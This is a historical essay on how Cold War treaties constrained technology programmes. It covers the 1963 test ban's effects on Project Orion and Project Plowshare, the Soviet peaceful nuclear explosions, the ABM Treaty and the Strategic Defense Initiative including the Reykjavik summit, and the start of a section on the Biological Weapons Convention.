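In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. He also proposed an international agency to handle nuclear materials for peaceful purposes, which became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The IAEA promotes nuclear power and inspects national programmes, but it does not own mines or run plants. Summerscales calls it a weaker but more realistic version of the Authority, because prospectors had found by the 1950s that uranium was far more plentiful than the consultants had believed, which made a monopoly of the ore unworkable.

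The IAEA therefore works in roughly the conditions the consultants had thought hopeless, with inspectors checking plants that belong to rival states. Technology has helped it in ways they did not foresee. Its inspectors now all train at Los Alamos on instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it, and satellites and air sampling can detect some activities from a distance. But the consultants' fears had some basis. Summerscales names India and Pakistan among the countries that received civilian help and went on to build bombs. The agency also asked much less of the two superpowers than either 1946 plan, since neither country had to hand over a mine, a factory or a weapon.

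## The 1963 test ban, nuclear-powered rockets and nuclear excavation

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and according to the US National Archives it took effect on 10 October. The treaty was far narrower than either plan of 1946. It restricted only where the signatories could set off nuclear explosions and did not limit their arsenals or factories.

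The ban applied to every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose, so it affected two American projects with civilian aims. Project Orion was a plan for a spacecraft driven by a series of atomic explosions. Project Plowshare was meant to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours and to free natural gas from rock. Both had ended by 1977. But the Soviet Union carried out 122 peaceful explosions under the same treaty, so the treaty alone cannot explain why the American projects failed.

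### What the treaty prohibits

Article I of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. A second clause forbids explosions anywhere else, which in practice means underground, only if they cause "radioactive debris to be present" outside the borders of the country responsible. The clause sets no minimum amount, so on a strict reading a government breaks the treaty if anyone detects a trace abroad.

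Both superpowers could accept these terms because they expected to go on testing weapons underground. They also agreed that the treaty would be easy to verify, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. A ban on underground tests would have been harder to check. In 1958, American negotiators argued that a bomb set off inside a large cavity would produce a seismic signal 100 to 300 times weaker than usual, but the Soviet delegation refused to consider the idea (Nordyke 1996, *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*). The 1963 treaty avoided this problem by allowing underground tests. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it was a closed deal, which each side could verify from outside.

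Peaceful nuclear explosions had troubled negotiators since 1958 because any of them can double as a weapons test. A team that sets off a new device to dig a harbour also learns whether the design works. The size of the blast or a little debris may be enough to show this, even without special instruments. This is a severe case of what Vaynman and Volpe call low distinguishability.

In talks on a complete test ban between 1958 and 1962, the two sides looked for ways to allow peaceful nuclear explosions without letting either side test new weapons. The United States suggested using a guarded stockpile of devices made before the ban. The Soviet Union wanted the blueprints of every device and the right to look inside it. The Americans accepted this in March 1961, although it meant giving up secrets, but the talks ended in January 1962 without a treaty. The first American draft in 1963 still allowed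 peaceful explosions where tests were otherwise banned, if all the parties agreed, but the Americans dropped this exemption after Soviet negotiators objected. American officials therefore had good reason to know that the treaty might harm Plowshare.

### A spacecraft driven by bombs

Orion began in the spring of 1958 at General Atomic, a company in San Diego, in response to the first Soviet satellites. Its leader, Theodore Taylor, had worked on weapons at Los Alamos. Dyson, a physicist who worked with Taylor, explains in *Death of a Project* (1965) what the team hoped to gain.

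An ordinary rocket gets its push from hot gas, and the engine can stand only so much heat. Dyson puts the fastest practical exhaust at about 4 kilometres per second for chemical rockets and 8 for rockets that heat their gas in a nuclear reactor. These limits matter because a rocket's weight grows exponentially with the speed it has to gain:

starting weight ÷ final weight = e^(Δv/V)

Here Δv is the total change of speed that the mission requires, V is the speed of the exhaust, and e is about 2.7. For a change of 20 kilometres per second, a chemical rocket has to start about 150 times as heavy as it ends. With exhaust at 8 kilometres per second, the ratio falls to about 12.

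Orion avoided the heat limit by keeping the reaction outside the ship. The ship would throw a bomb out behind it, and the bomb would explode at a distance. The debris would push the ship forward but touch it too briefly to do more than superficial damage. Shock absorbers would soften the jolt, and the ship would then throw out the next bomb. The team drew up detailed designs for a ship to carry eight people and 100 tons of cargo to Mars and back. Chemical rockets would have lifted this version into space before it used any bombs. That would have reduced the fallout, but exploding the bombs in space would still have broken the treaty.

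The team never built the ship, but in 1959 they tested models about three feet across, using three-pound charges of ordinary explosive in coffee cans instead of bombs. According to the San Diego Reader's *The Amazing San Diego Atomic Put-Put Rocket*, the first two broke up in flight, while the third climbed to 100 feet and came down by parachute. This showed that a series of explosions could propel a craft, but not that the craft could survive nuclear ones. The rest of the work was physics experiments, component tests and design studies. The project cost $10 million over seven years.

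Dyson blames the Defense Department, NASA, the promoters of the test ban and the scientific community for the end of Project Orion in January 1965. The Pentagon's research agency paid for Orion at first but dropped it in 1960. The Air Force took over, but by law it could fund only military projects, so its officials had to argue each year that a ship for exploring the planets met an immediate military need. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was not convinced and refused to let the project grow.

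NASA showed no official interest in Orion until 1963, when it paid for a small study. In 1964 the Air Force said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution, and that December NASA declined. Dyson thought NASA's leaders were mainly afraid of losing public support, because anyone who heard about Orion would imagine a shipload of bombs going off at once and destroying half of Florida. Scientists didn't help either, since a researcher whom NASA had just refused half a million dollars for a telescope was unlikely to campaign for a rocket costing billions.

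Most of the people who worked to get the treaty had never heard of Orion. Some of the President's science advisers had, but they knew it as an Air Force scheme for large military operations in space, and were glad to stop it. In Retro Report's *Freeman Dyson*, an interview filmed much later, Dyson gives the treaty more weight. He recalls testifying to the Senate in favour of it, although it "meant death to Orion".

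The treaty made it illegal to fly the ship, even as a test, and no agency was likely to spend billions on a ship it could not fly. But the project had been struggling for money since 1960, and it lasted 17 months after the signing. Dyson left well before the end, and in Web of Stories' *Project Orion* he says that by then the team had more or less stopped dreaming of flying to Mars themselves. He also told Web of Stories that fallout had looked like the main obstacle early on. His calculations suggested that it would kill far fewer people than coal mining or traffic, but this was unlikely to persuade a public already worried about fallout.

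Dyson described Orion as the first major expansion of technology in modern times to be suppressed for political reasons, but this overstates what existed. Orion had spent less than 1% of the few billion dollars he thought it would need, and no government had decided to fund the rest. The treaty blocked a large programme that might have grown out of the study, but McNamara's refusals and NASA's fear of an accident would probably have prevented it anyway.

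### Plowshare and the canal

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the country's nuclear weapons and promoted civilian nuclear power, set up Plowshare in 1957. *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives* (Pell, 2023) traces one of the programme's main ideas to the 1956 Suez crisis, which led a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory to wonder whether bombs could dig a replacement canal. Excavation got most of the early effort because it looked like the simplest and most profitable use of nuclear explosives.

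In July 1962 the AEC set off a 104-kiloton device 194 metres under the Nevada desert, in a test called Sedan. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The explosion left a crater roughly 400 metres wide and 100 metres deep.

A blast like this has to break through the surface, and some of its radioactive debris escapes with the earth. The treaty came a year later and allowed such explosions only if the debris stayed within the country. The AEC still carried out five more cratering tests between 1964 and 1968. According to Nordyke, it considered them legal unless enough debris crossed the border to be traced to a recent test. Pell describes a looser reading, in which only radioactivity above international safety standards would count as a violation. The AEC also developed explosives that got more of their energy from fusion, which leaves much less long-lived fallout than fission. This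 work had begun in Plowshare's first year, so the treaty at most made it more urgent.

Neither reading would have allowed a canal through Central America. When the Senate considered the treaty, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, said that a project of that size in a small country would require a new negotiation. Even so, in September 1964 Congress authorised $17.5 million for a study of a sea-level canal to replace the one in Panama. The commission in charge considered routes through Panama, Colombia, Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Based on its fallout maps, as many as 30,000 people might have had to leave their homes.

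The tests gave little reason to trust these maps. Palanquin, a 4.3-kiloton test in 1965, sent debris 2,500 metres above the ground, and the cloud almost drifted into Canada. In December 1968 a larger test, Schooner, released radioactivity beyond the test site. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, the government approved no more crater tests after that. Two years later the canal commission advised Washington against any plans that depended on nuclear excavation.

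The debris clause counted against the canal, because fallout from the blasts could now breach a treaty with the Soviet Union. But concern about fallout had ended one project before there was a treaty. The AEC wanted to blast a harbour out of the Alaskan coast, 48 kilometres from an Inupiat village whose people lived partly on caribou. The villagers organised against it, and ecologists confirmed that radioactivity passed from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate them. The AEC abandoned the plan in 1962.

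The treaty barely restricted some of Plowshare's work, and that work gives a better idea of what would have happened without the treaty. Between 1967 and 1973 the AEC and several energy companies set off nuclear explosives at three sites in New Mexico and Colorado to crack rock that held natural gas. The explosions were so deep underground that almost no debris could escape. The wells at the first two sites produced more gas, but it contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the companies never managed to sell any. At the third site, Rio Blanco, three 33-kiloton explosives in one shaft were meant to create a single tall cavity, but they made separate ones.

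The gas work cost more than $80 million. In 1967 the government raised industry's share of the field costs from 50% to 90%, which discouraged other sponsors. Plowshare also met public opposition. In Pennsylvania, 4,600 people signed a petition against a plan to store gas in a cavity made by a nuclear explosion, and the company withdrew in 1968. Plowshare closed in 1977, after 27 tests.

*Project Plowshare* (Kaufman, 2012) is the main history of the programme. In his review, the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin says the book makes clear that Plowshare was "hindered most by the test ban", though he also mentions cost overruns, bad predictions and a collapse of public trust in the AEC. His reading seems right for the canal, which Seaborg himself thought the treaty obstructed, but it is less convincing for the programme as a whole, because the gas work was legal and failed just as completely. Without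 the treaty, a successful harbour or canal might have won Plowshare more support, but people would have had to accept much more fallout than the gas wells produced, and they objected even to the wells.

### 122 Soviet explosions under the same treaty

In 1958 the head of the Soviet delegation at a nuclear conference in Geneva called Plowshare a cover for weapons tests. The Soviet Union started its own programme seven years later, when the treaty was already in force. Its first explosion, on 15 January 1965, used a 140-kiloton device under the dry bed of the Chagan river in Kazakhstan. The crater was 408 metres across and 100 metres deep, almost the same size as Sedan's. Its raised edge dammed the river to make a reservoir, and local cattle were still drinking from it in the 1990s.

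About 20% of the explosion's radioactivity escaped into the air, and both the United States and Japan detected some of it over Japan. On 19 January the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that it had found debris, in amounts too small to harm anyone, and that the State Department had asked the Soviet government to explain. American officials took the explosion for a weapons test that had leaked by accident. The Soviet government replied that the explosion had taken place deep underground and that the leak was too small for any fallout to have left the country. After a few more exchanges, both governments dropped the matter.

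Chagan leaked so much radioactivity partly because the device was too close to the surface. Engineers compare craters by scaled depth, which is the depth in metres divided by the yield in kilotons raised to the power 1/3.4. Chagan's was 42. The Soviet team increased the scaled depth to 47 for a second crater that October, and only 3.5% of the radioactivity escaped, although the wet rock at Chagan probably accounts for some of the difference. Even 3.5% of the radioactivity from a large explosion could easily be detectable abroad.

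Neither government wanted to read the clause strictly, because doing so would have caused trouble for both weapons programmes. The National Security Archive (2013), which publishes declassified documents, found that debris from each side's underground tests sometimes crossed borders after 1963. It also found that an informal understanding kept the complaints out of public view, though they continued privately for years. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, sent when Henry Kissinger was Secretary of State, American officials said that a Soviet reply about debris had not given them "adequate reassurance". The clause's effect on peaceful explosions therefore depended on how much debris each government was prepared to overlook.

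Most of the 122 Soviet explosions did not raise the issue, because 112 were meant to stay underground and only ten were for craters and dams. Geologists used 39 to map the structure of the Earth's crust with shock waves. Another 25 made underground cavities for storage, mostly in salt, and 21 were attempts to increase the flow of oil or gas. Engineers used five to try to seal runaway gas wells and succeeded with four. The American programme carried out only five contained field experiments.

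The treaty was the same for both countries, so it cannot explain this gap. Soviet ministries sponsored the work and did not have to persuade private investors. They also faced little public opposition, partly because the public often didn't know about the explosions. In 1979 engineers set off a small nuclear device in a working Ukrainian coal mine to make gas explosions less likely, and did not tell the people who lived nearby. The Soviet total of 122 explosions may also include disguised weapons work. Nordyke suggests that a series of explosions in salt near the Caspian Sea might have been weapons tests moved from the usual site, since their yields varied too much for their supposed purpose. If he is right, the total overstates how useful the Soviet Union found the technology.

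The Soviet Union also planned a canal, to carry water from the Pechora river, which flows to the Arctic, into the Kama and on to the shrinking Caspian Sea. Engineers would have dug the central 65 kilometres with several hundred nuclear explosives, firing up to 20 at a time. In a 1971 trial, they fired a row of three 15-kiloton devices. The trench was 700 metres long, but its wet sides collapsed, leaving it only 10 to 15 metres deep. The United States and Sweden detected debris from the trial and protested.

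Soviet officials knew that the full canal would be hard to reconcile with the treaty. The Russian text was slightly less restrictive than the English because it refers to radioactive "fallout" rather than "debris", and so might permit gases to drift across a border. Between 1969 and the mid-1970s, Soviet officials held technical talks with the Americans, hoping to agree on safety limits that would allow large excavations, but the talks settled nothing. The treaty left the canal legally doubtful for two decades but did not force Moscow to give it up. Planning continued until the mid-1980s and ended after scientists and officials had objected to the environmental effects of diverting so much Arctic water.

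### Yield limits and observers

*On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), by a participant in the next round of negotiations, points out that the superpowers could test weapons of any size underground until the mid-1970s. In 1974 they agreed to limit weapons tests to 150 kilotons, which revived the old difficulty that a government could get around the limit by calling a larger test peaceful. By then Plowshare was fading, and the Americans wanted the same limit for every explosion. The Soviet delegation, led by one of its country's main advocates of peaceful explosions, wanted 400 to 600 kilotons so that the canal could go ahead.

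The United States and the Soviet Union settled the matter in a separate agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976. It limits each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons but allows several at once with a total of up to 1,500. If the total is above 150, the other side may send observers and place instruments in holes near the explosives to measure each one. Otherwise, a government could hide an oversized weapon in a group of small charges. The two sides must also exchange detailed information about the site. Nordyke thinks the limits would have been enough for the Soviet canal, although the largest salvo in the original plans was 3,000 kilotons, twice the permitted total.

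This was the first American arms control agreement to provide for on-site observation. The Soviet Union had refused inspectors for years, but it accepted them for a project that it wanted to build, at remote sites away from its weapons laboratories. The transparency-security trade-off was mild because observers would see little that was secret. No observers were ever sent under these rules, since neither country carried out a group explosion large enough to require them. In the late 1980s negotiators tightened the rules to include inspection of explosions above 35 kilotons, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, after they had stopped peaceful explosions altogether.

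The Soviet programme of peaceful nuclear explosions eventually ended because of efforts to stop weapons tests. When talks on a complete test ban resumed in the autumn of 1977, the United States refused any exemption for peaceful explosions. Soviet negotiators informally suggested three ways to keep them, including a joint programme to design and build the devices. The Americans paid little attention. That November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to give up peaceful explosions for as long as a complete ban lasted. The talks failed for other reasons, and the explosions continued.

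The last Soviet peaceful nuclear explosion took place in September 1988. The following year Mikhail Gorbachev halted weapons tests, and the halt apparently covered peaceful explosions too. Some uses had already disappointed Soviet engineers. Almost half of the salt cavities at the two main sites had failed, and the oil industry never adopted the technique on a large scale. But the seismic surveys were still yielding useful data, so the programme might well have continued in a smaller form if Gorbachev had exempted it. His decision was unilateral, and the 1963 treaty did not require it. When talks on a complete ban resumed in 1994, China argued for exempting peaceful explosions, though it had never shown any interest in them before. It gave way in June 1996, and that year's comprehensive test ban, which has yet to enter into force, prohibits peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests.

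## The 1972 missile defence treaty and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, limited defences against long-range missiles. In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for the kind of defence that the treaty prohibited. By 1993 it had cost over $30 billion, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, and the United States had deployed none of it. SDI is a better test than Orion of how a treaty can affect a programme that a government wants, because SDI had a president's support and Orion never had a government's full support. However, SDI's engineers also faced problems unrelated to the treaty, which makes the treaty's effect hard to isolate.

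### Why the superpowers limited their defences

By the late 1960s either superpower could devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, which gave both a strong reason not to start a war. A good missile defence could weaken that reason, because a side that could destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest in flight might be tempted to strike first. Its rival would probably respond by building more missiles. The 1972 treaty banned nationwide defences so that, as Cameron explains in *What History Can Teach* (2020), both countries remained vulnerable to a devastating second strike.

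Money and domestic politics also shaped the treaty. In 1969 the Nixon administration proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites, and the Senate approved the first phase only on the vice-president's casting vote. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control*, that vote changed the Pentagon's position. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expected American defences to be far better than Soviet ones, but he doubted that Congress would pay for more than two sites, so he came to favour a treaty that held the Soviet Union to the same number. When senators later hinted that they might fund more, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to every Soviet one, and the Soviet Union refused. For the United States, the treaty at first mostly confirmed a limit that Congress had already set.

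The treaty, as given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, allowed each country one missile defence site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos. Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles, and a country's two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a national system. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit each country to one site.

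In Article V, both countries also promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Such systems could cover a whole country and would be harder to count than fixed launchers on land.

Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. This worked well for anything large. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which violated the treaty's requirement that new early-warning radars stand at the edge of a country and face outwards. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Satellites could not show what happened inside laboratories, and the treaty did not restrict research that stopped short of testing. According to Maurer, the American officials who hoped to gain an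 advantage from the treaty insisted that it leave room for future technology and allow withdrawal at six months' notice.

### Safeguard opens and closes

The United States used its allowance to defend missile silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Its Safeguard system had 30 long-range interceptors, meant to destroy warheads above the atmosphere, and 70 short-range ones for any that got through. All 100 interceptors carried nuclear warheads. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, says the system became fully operational on 28 September 1975, while the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) gives 1 October. Lang also says that a House committee recommended closing it on the day it became fully operational. The mission formally ended on 10 February 1976, though the Army kept one radar to warn of attacks.

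The treaty permitted Safeguard, so it cannot have directly forced the site to close. According to Gigafact (2025), Congress cited high cost, limited effectiveness and concerns about arms control. The treaty contributed to the first two, because a single site with 100 interceptors still needed enormous radars and could do little against a large Soviet attack. But the Soviet Union faced the same limit and kept its system around Moscow.

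### What SDI was meant to build

In a speech on 23 March 1983, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), Reagan imagined technology that would make the threat of ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete". SDI's planners wanted several layers of defence, each destroying some of the missiles or warheads that got past the one before.

The most valuable layer would attack missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when their engines are burning. A missile is easy to see then, and a single hit destroys all its warheads before they separate. But the boost phase happens over or near the enemy's territory, so many of the weapons would have to be in orbit, where Article V banned them. The early plans relied heavily on directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams). The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense*, an advocate's account from 1984, describes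 a plan to spend $10.5 billion on finding and tracking targets and $11.7 billion on ways to destroy them.

Congress never gave Reagan all the money he requested for SDI. He requested $4.8 billion for fiscal 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Committee Cuts ‘Star Wars’ Funding* reported that senators had approved $3.4 billion, and the final figure was $3.2 billion. The Pentagon requested about $37 billion for 1988 to 1992, according to the Congressional Budget Office (1987), but Missile Defense Agency figures show that Congress provided about $18 billion. SDI would therefore have moved more slowly than planned even without the treaty.

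### The dispute over Article V

On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences using new kinds of technology. This became known as the broad reading. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the argument for it. Article II describes a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and Sofaer took Article V's ban to cover only those. Under Agreed Statement D, a note attached to the treaty, the two governments would discuss how to limit any future defences "based on other physical principles". Sofaer thought this note would be pointless if Article V had already banned such defences.

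Supporters of the narrow reading replied that the word "currently" meant the list only gave examples, so Article V applied to any defence that moved or orbited. The note still had a purpose, because Article V does not mention new kinds of defence at fixed sites on land.

| Work on a laser or other new type of defence | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Allowed | Allowed |
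| Developing and testing it at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developing and testing it in space, in the air, at sea or on a vehicle | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying it anywhere | Banned without a new agreement | Banned without a new agreement |

Members of Congress and allied governments protested. Within days Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise, in which the administration called the broad reading legally correct but promised to run SDI under the narrow one.

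Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered Sofaer in three speeches in March 1987. He examined what officials had told the Senate in 1972, how both governments had behaved since, and the secret record of the negotiations. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had told senators in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype went into field tests. Nunn argued that the Senate had approved the treaty on that understanding, and that a president could not change its meaning alone. The negotiating record was ambiguous in places, but the 1972 testimony was clear and makes Nunn's case much stronger than Sofaer's.

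Congress then used a defence law of December 1987 to limit SDI's funding to tests that the Pentagon had planned under the narrow reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993.

By then the Pentagon had been designing tests around Article V for years. In September 1986, in an experiment called Delta 180, it steered one spacecraft into another. Because the target was an orbiting spacecraft and not a ballistic missile in flight, officials could say they had not tested a missile defence. The Pentagon also had to keep experimental sensors within the treaty. One was the Airborne Optical Adjunct, an infrared sensor carried by an aircraft (listed in Reagan Library, 2025). The Pentagon said it would be too limited to replace a radar that the treaty restricted.

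The narrow reading of the treaty ruled out any trial of a complete space weapon against a ballistic missile. Engineers had to run less realistic tests, so they learned less from each one. This probably mattered little in the 1980s because, as Maurer notes, the new technologies were too immature to justify testing or deployment.

### Reykjavik and the offer to share

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev proposed that they halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and confine work on space defences to the laboratory. He said neither side could safely make deep cuts while the other might be preparing a missile defence. His worry made sense, because a defence that could stop only a few hundred warheads matters more when the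 other side has fewer missiles.

On the first afternoon Reagan offered a treaty under which the two countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of SDI. Defences would protect both countries against cheating and against any "madman" who acquired a bomb. According to the American record, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. He said the United States would not give his country oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, and that handing over its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that the president knew what the project contained.

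Reagan tried again the next morning, describing a binding treaty on sharing research, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He said the United States would honour the treaty out of self-interest, because technology that everyone had would threaten no one. He compared SDI to the gas masks that people kept after the First World War although governments had outlawed poison gas. Gorbachev did not accept this, but he said that research could continue and that laboratories could test equipment and even build mock-ups.

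Gorbachev had good reasons to distrust the offer. Reagan was promising technology that did not exist, and another president would be in office long before it did. Reagan also gave up almost nothing by making the promise, so by Kydd's account of costly signals it was weak evidence of good intentions. Full sharing would have run into the transparency-security trade-off, because someone who knows exactly how a defence works is better placed to defeat it. Article IX of the ABM Treaty also forbade both countries to transfer missile defences to other states, so the two governments would probably have had to amend it. Reagan returned to the idea so often that he may well have meant it, but he could not commit his successors or the Pentagon.

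The main dispute in the final session, recorded in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986), was over the word "laboratories". Both sides' drafts would have kept them in the treaty for ten years and halved strategic weapons within five. The American draft permitted "research, development and testing which is permitted by the ABM Treaty". The Soviet draft banned tests of space components in space and allowed research and testing only in laboratories. After a break, Gorbachev asked whether the latest American text had deliberately left out laboratories, and Reagan said it had. Since the governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted, the American wording left room for the broad reading.

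Reagan and Gorbachev briefly seemed close to a much larger agreement. Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Gorbachev then returned to his demand that SDI testing be confined to the laboratory. Reagan answered that he had promised Americans not to give up SDI and that conservatives at home were already attacking him. He asked Gorbachev to drop the word "laboratory" as a favour. Gorbachev said he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he allowed tests in space. He offered to sign within two minutes if Reagan would ban research in space. Reagan stood up, and the meeting ended.

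The Americans disagreed about how much the restriction would have hampered SDI. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, later argued that it would hardly have affected research at such an early stage. A Pentagon paper in the name of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, printed with Ikle's *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*, warned that defining what SDI could not do would injure it, "probably fatally". Talking points quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* describe SDI as a programme to show by the early 1990s whether effective defences were feasible. The ten-year restriction to laboratory work would have lasted until 1996, so it would have delayed any demonstration in space but left most of the basic research unaffected.

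Gorbachev was inconsistent about the danger of SDI. On the first day he told Reagan that it did not worry the Soviet Union militarily, because the Soviets could respond more cheaply. On the second day he said that a space defence would let the United States destroy the Soviet deterrent. His advisers may have advised him poorly. In *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* (Hoover Press), Kataev, a Soviet official, regrets that Soviet specialists paid too little attention to American scientists who had criticised SDI on technical grounds.

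Politburo notes described by the National Security Archive show that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording by 30 October, but the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken the president. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from SDI, and the INF Treaty followed that December. SDI had therefore held up an agreement at Reykjavik, though generals and allied governments might have blocked the abolition of nuclear weapons anyway.

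### The treaty and the technical obstacles

In April 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of directed-energy weapons by a panel with access to secret data. The panel concluded that, even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether such weapons would be effective and survive an attack. Chemical lasers, for example, would need at least 100 times more power, in a well-focused beam, to destroy missiles in the boost phase. These technical obstacles limited lasers more than the treaty did. Gorbachev had wanted to confine the work to laboratories for about as long as the panel thought the research would take.

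The study did not cover rocket interceptors, which needed less new physics and became more important to SDI as work on lasers fell short of expectations. By the early 1990s the leading project was Brilliant Pebbles, which would have put large numbers of small interceptors in orbit. The GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* describes a plan to spend about $90 billion on SDI between 1991 and 2005, with Brilliant Pebbles receiving more than any other project. The treaty mattered more for these interceptors, because the United States could not have deployed them without amending it or leaving.

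Congress was still willing to fund research. In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Program Blooms as Cold War Fades* (1991) reported that Congress had voted a record $4.15 billion for SDI. In January 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin proposed that Russia and the United States build a global defence together. Officials from both countries discussed the idea that year, but the Clinton administration did not pursue it.

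In 1993 the Clinton administration cut Brilliant Pebbles back to a research project and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not prohibit. Clinton's officials valued the treaty, but the Soviet threat had also disappeared, and Iraq had recently fired short-range missiles at American troops. The treaty made it easier to stop Brilliant Pebbles, but the change of government and the new threat explain the timing better.

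### After the American withdrawal

By the late 1990s supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready for serious testing and worried about small arsenals in countries such as North Korea. Clinton asked Russia to relax the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, on 13 June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* identifies Article V's ban on mobile and space-based defences as the provision Bush's officials thought was restricting them.

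Missile defence spending rose from $4.8 billion in fiscal 2001 to $7.8 billion in 2002, and by Missile Defense Agency figures it stayed between $7.4 billion and $9.4 billion a year until 2016. Most of the rise came before the US withdrawal from the treaty took effect. Both the rise and the withdrawal probably happened because the president wanted missile defences and the attacks of September 2001 had alarmed Congress.

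What the United States built after 2002 is better evidence of the treaty's effect. It placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect the whole country from a small attack. The treaty had allowed 100 interceptors at one site but banned nationwide defence, so it would have prohibited this deployment. The Navy developed ship-based interceptors, and in 2020 one destroyed a mock intercontinental missile in a test that Article V would have prohibited. The Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency mounted a laser on a Boeing 747, and it shot down a missile in a 2010 test. The government cancelled the project soon afterwards as impractical, and it put no interceptors into orbit.

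The treaty had therefore held back a thin national defence and some useful work at sea. There is little sign that it had held back a shield against a full Russian attack, since the United States did not build one after withdrawing. Even so, in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. He had political reasons to say so, and Russia might have built some of them anyway, but the treaty's drafters had expected missile defences to prompt new offensive weapons.

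In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in space. That May he put its cost at $175 billion and said it would be working before his term ends in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the same month that the space interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system meant to stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. As of 2026, Golden Dome is still in development.

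The United States has been free to put interceptors in orbit since 2002, but the idea became attractive again only after private companies had made launches much cheaper. Supporters can still reasonably say that thirty years under Article V slowed the work, and that Brilliant Pebbles might have flown in the 1990s without it.

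## The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Satellite images had revealed the radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the ABM Treaty, but they could not show whether a laboratory was making biological weapons.

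### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It has 189 member states, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of such weapons. Under Article I of the convention, states must never develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins if their kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes.

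The biological weapons ban allows a government to own dangerous germs for some purposes. Vaccine makers often have to grow the organism they are vaccinating against, and an army needs samples to test its defences. The steel tanks that factories use to ferment antibiotics could also grow a weapon, but banning them would have closed much of the pharmaceutical industry. The drafters therefore made the rule depend on what a government intended. The 1946 plan for an atomic authority would have avoided judging intentions by putting all uranium under one owner, but nobody could do that with microbes.

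The convention sets no maximum quantities. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States and the Soviet Union removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the original British draft. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

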